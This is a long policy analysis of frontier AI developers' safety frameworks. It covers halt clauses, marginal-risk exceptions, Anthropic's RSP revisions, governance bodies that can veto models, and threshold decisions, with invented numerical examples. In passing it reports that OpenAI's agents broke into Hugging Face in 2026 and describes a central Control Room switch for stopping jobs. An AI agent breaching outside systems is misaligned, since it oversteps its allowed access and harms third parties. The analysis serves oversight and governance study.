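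A company can write any of these controls as a list of measures or as a result to achieve. Anthropic has moved steadily from measures to results. It replaced many specific measures with broader standards in October 2024, and in 2026 it concluded that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid" and asked for arguments instead. There is a good case for this, since a list written in 2023 would have missed attacks that nobody had yet thought of. But an auditor can check whether two people must approve access to the weights, while whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ a great deal.

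OpenAI's criteria have a similar weakness. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2 of the framework, the company promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards, since OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient.

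### From a tolerance to a blocking rate

A stated risk tolerance would close much of that gap, because it implies a target for the control. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success. With an unguarded model, each has a 1% chance. The model then adds

100 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.9 expected attacks per year.

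Suppose also that the developer will accept at most 0.01 added attacks per year, or one per century. The safeguards may then let through only 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%, of the added risk, so the required blocking rate is

1 − 0.01 / 0.9 ≈ 98.9%.

A developer whose safeguards block 95% would be left with 0.045 added attacks a year, more than four times its tolerance.

The target depends on the assumed number of attempts. The safeguards must block about 99.9% of the added risk if there are 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, while 88.9% is enough if there are ten. Nobody knows the true number, which is one reason companies avoid this kind of calculation. But if a developer published its guess, outsiders could at least challenge it.

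The example also shows why a test of a single filter can mislead. The 98.9% applies to attackers, who can try again, not to individual messages. If a filter stops 98.9% of tries and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 63 tries has a better than even chance of getting through. To keep that chance to 1.1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.98% of tries. A company could also ban people who keep trying, so the speed of detection also matters.

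Adding a layer helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the other layers miss. Two independent layers that each block 90% of attackers together block 99%, which just meets the target. If the same jailbreak defeats both, the second layer adds nothing, and 0.09 added attacks a year remain, nine times the developer's tolerance.

The same risk tolerance also has to cover theft of the model's weights. Suppose the developer allots half of it to misuse through its products and half to theft, and assumes that stolen weights would give every group the model without safeguards for a year. The safeguards must then block 99.4% of the added risk, and the yearly chance of theft must stay below about 0.6%. An outsider could then ask whether the developer's security can keep the chance of theft that low.

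The published frameworks of the leading companies rarely contain anything like this derivation. Anthropic recommends that using or stealing a model should not make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Its promise about classifiers uses an earlier product as the standard, which prevents backsliding but does not show that the earlier product was good enough. OpenAI comes a little closer in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it sets a severity of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It then compares the remaining risk with "acceptable levels" but gives no probability for them, so nobody can work out what blocking rate OpenAI needs.

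### What has to stop

A halt clause determines what the company must do if a required control is missing. Some halts only require it to withhold a product, which costs revenue but lets it keep using the model and training its successor. Others require it to stop training. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses, including the version that Anthropic replaced.

| Policy | What stops | What lets work resume | Where the discretion lies |
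|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Release; large-scale internal use if safeguards against misalignment are missing | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No figure for "sufficiently" |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Further development | Specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | OpenAI writes the standard |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Release | Added measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level | No figure for "acceptable" |
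| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Training and release | Measures that keep risk below acceptable levels | No figure for "acceptable" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and release, for models past the AI research threshold, in two competitive situations | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, parity with careful rivals, or loss of a significant lead | "Clear evidence", "strong argument", "significant lead" |

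OpenAI's Critical clause is the firmest of those now in force because it halts development regardless of what rivals do. Its weakness is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it could do without building them. OpenAI's general rule requires safeguards to be in place while it develops a Critical model, so a fair reading of the two together requires OpenAI to implement the safeguards as well as specify them. But a company in a hurry could still use the clause's narrower wording to justify restarting sooner.

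In its December 2025 count, METR found that, among the other large developers, Google DeepMind and Meta had conditions for halting both deployment and development. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had them only for deployment, so METR found no point at which a missing safeguard would require it to stop training. A halt clause also depends on the threshold that triggers it. Google DeepMind's staff may move an alert threshold, so they can postpone the question of a halt without weakening the clause.

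All these clauses let work continue until someone finds that a threshold has been crossed and a control is missing. OpenAI has been building a system with the opposite default since its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's stated aspiration is a safety case, a complete argument with evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

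A rule of prior approval is better for safety than a threshold rule because, when a test is late or weak, work waits instead of continuing. This holds only if the reviewers are willing to refuse approval.

A halt also has to be technically possible, which is not trivial when thousands of automated jobs run at once. OpenAI has built a central switch called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report from November. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing an answer. If staff have stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If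 Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request. At the time of the report, this failure protection covered only frontier research and was due to cover the rest within days. A company with such a switch can no longer claim that stopping was impractical, but the switch doesn't determine when the company will use it.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

Several frameworks let a company relax its own requirements because of what other developers have done. The invented example illustrates the reasoning behind these marginal-risk clauses. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only half the added risk. If the first developer then lowers its own blocking rate from 98.9% to 60%, it adds little danger, because anyone who could exploit the weaker filter already has an easier option in the rival's model. Keeping the strict filter may protect almost nobody and annoy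 legitimate customers.

OpenAI has such a clause in version 2 of its framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. The article *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions the company set for itself:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
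- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, who would at least know that the exception was in use. OpenAI judges the other conditions itself. The last one, that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, is weak because it ties OpenAI's standard to that of a careless competitor. If the rival blocks 50%, OpenAI can meet the condition by blocking 60%. A third company with a similar clause could then point to OpenAI's 60%, and standards could keep falling while each company truthfully claimed to be safer than the one before it. The four conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards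 if the rival repairs its own.

The threshold in version 1.1 of Meta's framework contained an exception, because a model that only matched a rival's could escape its "uniquely enable" test. This design is more troubling than OpenAI's because OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing a requirement, while Meta would have found that the requirement did not apply and had no exception to announce. Meta's April 2026 wording removed the most obvious form of this problem.

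Anthropic puts the exception in the halt itself. In version 3.4, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

1. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until and unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
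2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
3. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

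"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research, so none of the promises to delay applies to a model that only helps people build biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but does not say it will halt if they prove inadequate.

The commitments also leave out what may be the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all approach automated AI research in the same quarter, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has no significant lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless rival is enough to stop it from applying. Anthropic would then not be bound to delay when the danger was greatest. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, and it admits that it will often lack the information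 to tell which scenario it is in.

Anthropic attaches some conditions of its own to marginal-risk arguments. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how that comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The decision needs higher-level approval when the argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small. An honest report of this kind would alarm readers, which makes the promise valuable but also raises doubts about how candid a company would be in writing one.

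### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions changed both the controls and the halt.

| Version | Effective | Main changes to controls and halts |
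|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Ties stricter safeguards to higher capability levels, with a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; makes the safeguards less prescriptive; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter controls automatically |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds capability thresholds; drops a commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance |
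| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations; makes commitments depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review of Risk Reports |
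| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold on which the promises to delay depend |

In the summary of version 2.2, the last version with the old promise, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 split this into two columns. One lists the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever others do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

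The columns differ most for the most capable models. For automated AI research, the recommendation calls for a strong argument that not even teams backed by the leading states could misuse or steal the model, and that not even the chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" security research projects, record all its critical development work and use AI to search the records for problems, assess its models' behaviour, and publish the findings. These measures are substantial, and some are stricter than anything in version 2.2. But they are commitments to do work, and the company could complete all of it without meeting the recommendation.

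The July 2026 change affects when the halt applies. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The promises to delay apply only to models past this threshold, so they would not apply in that situation, even if AI were by then doing most of the company's research.

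### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had done less than it hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later levels. The main example is RAND's SL5.

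Anthropic judged that defining the later safety levels to make compliance easy would go against the policy's intent. Instead, it openly changed the promise before reaching those levels. It justified the change with a collective-action argument. Society's concern is the total risk from all developers, and if a careful developer pauses while others do not, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

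The argument depends on a quantity that can be written down. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a careless developer creates a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe and a careful one adds 1 percentage point. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 5% to 4%. If it continues, and its research and example cut the careless developer's risk by a fraction r, the total is

1% + 4% × (1 − r).

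Continuing is safer only if this comes to less than 4%, which requires r to be greater than one quarter. So even if the rivals would carry on regardless, the careful developer's presence at the frontier has to make them substantially safer. Anthropic can point to some influence of this kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But much of that influence came from a policy that still contained the promise to pause.

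A pause might also have effects that the calculation leaves out, such as persuading a government that the danger is real or giving rivals' employees an argument for stopping too. It could equally achieve nothing and leave the company behind its rivals. People who agree about everything else can disagree about version 3.0 because they expect a pause to have different effects.

Critics say Anthropic broke its promise, and on the text alone the charge is hard to dismiss. By Anthropic's own account, the previous policy committed it to bring its absolute level of risk down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy does not include that commitment. A commitment to stop matters mainly when stopping is hard, which is also when rivals are close behind. A company that keeps the commitment only while it has a clear lead has given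 up the part that would have been hardest to keep.

The defence is that Anthropic always called the policy a living document, changed it openly, and did so before it needed the exception. Karnofsky's case for treating these frameworks as early products supports revision in general, and Anthropic revises often. But he defended rough first drafts because he expected companies to gradually settle the questions they had left open. The old policy had left the later safety levels largely undefined, and version 3.0 dealt with that by no longer requiring Anthropic to meet them alone. This may have been honest if the company believed it could not keep the promise, but it is still a retreat, and anyone who relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, has reason to feel misled.

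Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and promised to try not to weaken those goals simply because it cannot achieve them. This promise is awkward because one of Anthropic's three reasons for rewriting the policy was that it might be unable to achieve the old requirements.

By the end of 2026 OpenAI had reached a similar diagnosis. InfoCom reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards under which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. Careful companies could then keep building without a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI complained that it had paused its own training at a cost, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common standards are the right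 kind of remedy for a collective-action problem, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Until that is settled, each company can still cite its competitors' conduct to justify its own.

### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026, but the new version had apparently not appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

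OpenAI's later publications suggest that it was still working on a new framework. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, in its post on safety cases, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The November post describes the stages and reviews that the company now uses, which would fit naturally in a new framework but do not amount to one.

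Version 2 therefore still supplies the thresholds, the Critical halt and the exception for careless rivals, but OpenAI's practice has gone beyond it. The difference matters most for training. Version 2 allows a model below Critical to go on training without the safeguards that a Critical model needs, whereas under the newer guidelines a frontier reinforcement learning run should not continue without safety documentation, whatever the model's level. If OpenAI skipped that documentation for a model rated High, it would depart from its guidelines without necessarily breaching the framework. OpenAI could also drop the practice without going through the framework's amendment process, because so far it has described the practice only in posts on its website.

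## Who can stop a model: risk officers, committees and boards

A promise to halt work is only as good as somebody's power to enforce it. People often use the word "veto" for three different powers:

- **Approval.** Work cannot proceed until a particular person or body agrees. If they do nothing, the model waits.
- **Reversal.** A person or body can stop or undo a decision that someone else has taken. If they do nothing, the model goes ahead.
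- **Advice.** A person or body makes a recommendation, and whoever decides may ignore it.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday and its safety staff find a worrying test result on Thursday night. If the release needs the staff's approval, they can withhold it. If only a board committee can stop the release, someone has to tell the committee, which has to meet and act within hours. If the staff can only advise, they have to persuade the executive who chose the date.

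### The three lines of defence

Banks and other high-risk industries commonly separate the people who take risks from those who check them, an arrangement called the three lines of defence. Campos and colleagues recommend much the same roles for AI developers.

1. The first line is the managers who run the business. Each serious risk has an owner, a senior manager who answers for it and follows agreed rules about when to go ahead.
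2. The second line is a central risk function under a chief risk officer. Its staff track risks, challenge the managers' decisions, and prepare information for senior management and the board.
3. The third line is internal audit. Auditors test whether the other two lines work, and they report to a committee of the board so that the managers they examine cannot lean on them.

The board oversees all three. External auditors add expertise that the company's own auditors may lack, particularly on technical risks.

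Campos and colleagues would not give the chief risk officer a veto. They want the officer to answer for the risk management process but not to make risk decisions, because someone who makes a decision has a conflict of interest in criticizing it. They expect that without such an officer, deadlines and performance targets would sway senior managers at the expense of safety. Few AI companies seem to have one, since the median score for an executive risk officer was 0% in ratings by SaferAI, where most of the paper's authors work.

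A risk officer who can only advise still has some influence, because the risk function also informs the board, and a chief executive who ignores a warning must expect questions from the directors. This works only if the warning reaches the board intact. Campos and colleagues caution that managers at every level have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news, so the people at the top may hear only a small part of what they need to know.

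The evidence that these arrangements prevent disasters is weaker than their wide use suggests. Campos and colleagues argue from incentives and from established practice, such as the New York Stock Exchange's rule that listed companies have an internal audit function, but they do not measure how often risk officers changed decisions. Such measurements would be hard to interpret, because a company that appoints a strong risk officer is probably more cautious to begin with, and accidents prevented by a refusal cannot be counted.

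### Anthropic's two approvers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment in each Risk Report is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. In-house experts draft the report and other staff criticize it, and the two officers receive both the report and the criticism before they decide.

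GovAI notes that the first version of the policy, in 2023, already committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer now approves relevant decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees its implementation, and makes judgement calls about what it means. Staff can also report to the officer if they believe the company has broken its own rules.

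This gives the officer more power than Campos and colleagues would give a chief risk officer, but less independence. The same person helps decide whether a model may go ahead and how to interpret the rule that might stop it. Anthropic's staff can bypass the officer by reporting a suspected breach to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

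Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the officer, who can remove them, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. On a natural reading both must agree, which would give the officer a veto. But the policy describes the officer as a "designated member of staff", and chief executives can usually reassign staff. A chief executive might therefore be able to replace an officer who objected to a release with a more agreeable one. Anthropic could prevent this by letting only the board remove the officer. Internal auditors elsewhere report to the board for the same reason.

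Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body discussed below, usually learn of a decision after the two approvers have made it. They receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism, which should help them spot disagreements among staff. The board could presumably still intervene, as any board can with its chief executive, but the policy sets out no procedure for this.

The exception concerns marginal-risk arguments. If one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. It makes sense to require more approvals when a company knowingly proceeds in a dangerous situation, but the safeguard has three weaknesses:

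- Someone has to decide that the argument plays a "major role". Anthropic names nobody for this, so the decision probably falls to the chief executive and the officer, who could avoid further scrutiny by finding that the role was minor.
- The approval applies to the periodic Risk Report, not to each model. The board and the Trust may therefore be asked to approve the reasoning when the model is already in use.
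- The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, whose consent it does not need. It could therefore remove the Trust's right of approval over the Trust's objections, unless the trustees replaced enough directors first.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This gives them some legal room to refuse a profitable release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve that purpose.

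But allowing directors to put the public first does not give them a reason to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the Trust because the corporate form made directors accountable only to shareholders. Its five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company's planned stock market listing, states that the Trust generally elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who together hold a majority of the board's seats. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit points out. To stop an ordinary release that the chief executive and the officer had approved, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the board would then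 have to overrule the chief executive. The trustees can therefore reverse a release decision only indirectly, and probably too slowly to stop a release planned for the same week.

The Trust's majority was also fragile before the listing, because a single vacancy could remove it. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven board seats. The Trust elected directors to four of them, but one of those four was vacant. Directors need not vote in blocs, but if the six sitting directors had split according to who elected them, they would have tied three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie. With the vacant seat filled, the Trust's directors would have won four to three.

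The structure planned for the listing gives Anthropic's seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors outside Class T. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of a press report, states that the Trust elects three of the seven directors on its own and nominates a fourth. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to the fourth director's appointment or removal. If this account is right, the founders can block the Trust's choice for the deciding seat.

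Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, will sit on the company's nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board majority. The Trust's formal power therefore makes it easier for the founders to limit its actual influence.

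Existing trustees choose new ones. It is less clear who could abolish the Trust, because the agreement that governs it is not public. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the Trust, but presumes that the agreement allows a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also considers the trustees a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right on both points, the Trust is better suited to resisting outside investors than to stopping a dangerous model that the founders want to release.

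The Standard reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust fills both of their board seats. Anthropic's policy assigns duties to the board as a whole and gives this committee no separate power to approve or refuse a model.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

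OpenAI gives its specialists less formal power than Anthropic does, but it gives a board committee clearer power to intervene. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then assesses the residual risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

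The advisory group cannot veto a release, even if every member opposes it. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to approve it, and also has to run the business. The group is not fully independent either, since its members are company leaders, and those who work on products may have their own reasons to want a release.

OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees important launches and can hold one back "until safety concerns are resolved". The committee does not need the chief executive's consent, so it can overrule a decision to launch. This power covers releases, but the worst dangers of a Critical model can arise during training or internal use. Under the framework, the committee also oversees leadership's decisions on safeguards, which would include those during development,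 but OpenAI does not mention a power to halt in its summary of that role.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. This should reduce the pressure on its members to meet sales targets, but it may also give them less contact with the engineers who know how a model has behaved recently.

OpenAI now requires safety reviews between stages, and a model cannot move to the next stage unless someone approves it. But the committee's role in these reviews is unclear. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If "may" means that these steps are optional, the company can complete a review without either body.

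The people who supply evidence about a model's risks matter as much as those who act on it, so a report about OpenAI's preparedness team caused concern in August. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

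In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now lead the work on different risks, so the dispute is largely over whether "disbanded" is a fair description. Constantin's original article argued that no single team had an overview of all the risks any longer. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has one, and a reporting line to a head of safety is better than one to the head of a product. Still, one executive will find it harder to see how several risks combine than a team that works on all of them would. The timing was also poor, since the reported change came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and about a month before the company rated Astra Critical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays a further report that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had recently left.

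The table sets out the published powers at both companies.

| Body | Power over a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approval | No stated rule for disagreements or for removing the officer |
| Anthropic's board | Approval if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role; otherwise its general authority over the chief executive | Usually learns of decisions afterwards |
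| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approval in the same case; otherwise indirect reversal by electing and removing directors | Slow, and the founders may control the deciding seat |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Leadership may reject it |
| OpenAI's chief executive or delegate | Approval | Also responsible for the business |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reversal, by delaying a release | No equally explicit power over training |

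METR found that every framework contains some form of accountability, but this could mean either a committee that meets to discuss risks or a board that can cancel a launch. The finding therefore does not establish that anyone at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, G42 or xAI can stop a model.

### The case for an independent veto

Delaying a release mostly hurts the company commercially, while a dangerous release mostly harms other people, so someone who doesn't share the company's losses is more likely to weigh the two fairly. A second approver may also catch honest mistakes.

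The size of that benefit depends on how independently the second person thinks. Suppose that a chief executive approves 30% of the models that ought to wait and refuses 10% of those that are safe. (These numbers are invented.) A risk officer has the same error rates, and a model needs approval from both. If their mistakes are independent, the share of unsafe models that get through is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%,

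and the share of safe models that they hold back is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

Unsafe approvals fall by more than two thirds, but needless refusals almost double. If the officer copies the chief executive's decision half the time, unsafe approvals rise to 19.5%, halfway back to their original level. An officer who always copies it makes no difference. It therefore matters who can dismiss the officer, because an officer who fears dismissal will tend to agree with whoever has that power.

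The objection about delay arises because requiring approval leads to more needless refusals. Every model has to wait for approval, even an update that fixes a safety problem. A company that falls behind may also lose some of its influence over less careful rivals. Giving reviewers the power to reverse a decision causes less delay, because most models go ahead without a special meeting, but it only works if the reviewers hear about a problem in time. A company can limit the delay by requiring independent approval only for its most serious decisions, such as training a model past a Critical threshold.

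Another objection is that outside directors know less. A director with a full-time job elsewhere cannot master every test of every model, and one who does not understand the evidence may approve whatever management presents or refuse out of fear. This is a good argument against asking a distant board to make technical findings, but a weaker one against letting the board judge a disagreement that specialists have already explained, especially if the specialists can speak to it without the chief executive in the room.

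Reviewers' dependence on the company is harder to fix. A risk officer relies on it for a salary. Trustees without shares avoid the most obvious financial conflict, but the company still decides much of what they learn about its models. A test report that leaves out the worst result can mislead even a reviewer with complete job security.

As Campos and colleagues' separation of roles suggests, an officer who has approved a model has a reason to defend that approval when new evidence turns up. Executives may also take less care if they assume the officer will catch their mistakes.

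Some independent power to refuse seems justified for the most serious decisions, despite its drawbacks, and a board committee is better suited to hold it than a single employee. The risk officer could have the narrower power to suspend a release for a few days while the committee decides. That would give the specialists time to be heard without making them jointly responsible for every launch. The committee would need its own technical staff, and the chief executive should not be able to remove its members or the officer.

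### Signs of a veto from outside

To outsiders, a veto looks much like an ordinary delay. OpenAI has disclosed that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but it described this as a company decision. Outsiders cannot tell from the disclosure whether the advisory group objected, the board committee intervened, or the chief executive had wanted to release the model.

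A rejected warning would leave even less trace. If OpenAI's leadership released a model against the advice of its advisory group, the public would see the model but not the objection. OpenAI publishes its preparedness findings with each frontier release, but findings about a model's abilities alone don't show who argued against releasing it.

Anthropic's rules would leave somewhat more evidence. A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors should mean that the board and the Trust approved it. If they refused, the report might be late or its argument might change, but an outsider could not tell either from ordinary editing. The internal criticism goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

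Employees are a more promising source. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted final report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the Trust. The trustees could also use such a commentary to disclose a disagreement, though the scaling policy doesn't require them to.

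A company could disclose how its vetoes are used without revealing model weights or training methods. After a delay of perhaps six months, it could publish a list of its major decisions about models, with the date, the advisers' recommendation, the final decision and the body that made it. Outsiders could then see how often advisers had objected and how often executives had overruled them, which they cannot learn from a description of each body's powers.

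## What companies did when a threshold was reached

There is no published list of the decisions companies made when a threshold was reached, so the evidence has to come from launch announcements, system cards and press briefings. Between May 2025 and September 2026, these sources covered four cases in enough detail to compare what the company did with what it had promised.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

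Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It could no longer rule out, as it had for previous models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 could do so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision. ASL-3 required safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic announced both with the model, so it had no reason under its policy to delay the release.

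Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop, but version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the change minor. Its October 2024 plans had included a structured insider threat programme and simulated insider attacks.

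Anthropic argued for the narrower scope on the grounds that amateurs are more likely to exploit a jailbreak than to steal a model, and it may well be right. But a company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it invites suspicion that it could not meet the old one. Outsiders could read the exact change because Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy. They could also ask Opus 4 for prohibited help and see whether the safeguards blocked the request, but they could not check the security of the weights under either definition.

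OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Version 2 of its framework required High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before release. In June, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. It cited this precedent when it faced the same problem with Astra.

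More than a year later, OpenAI still hadn't settled the question. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, the company again rated a model High in biology as a precaution, and wrote that laboratory studies might eventually change the rating. Astra had exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests:

| Test of laboratory knowledge | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
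|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
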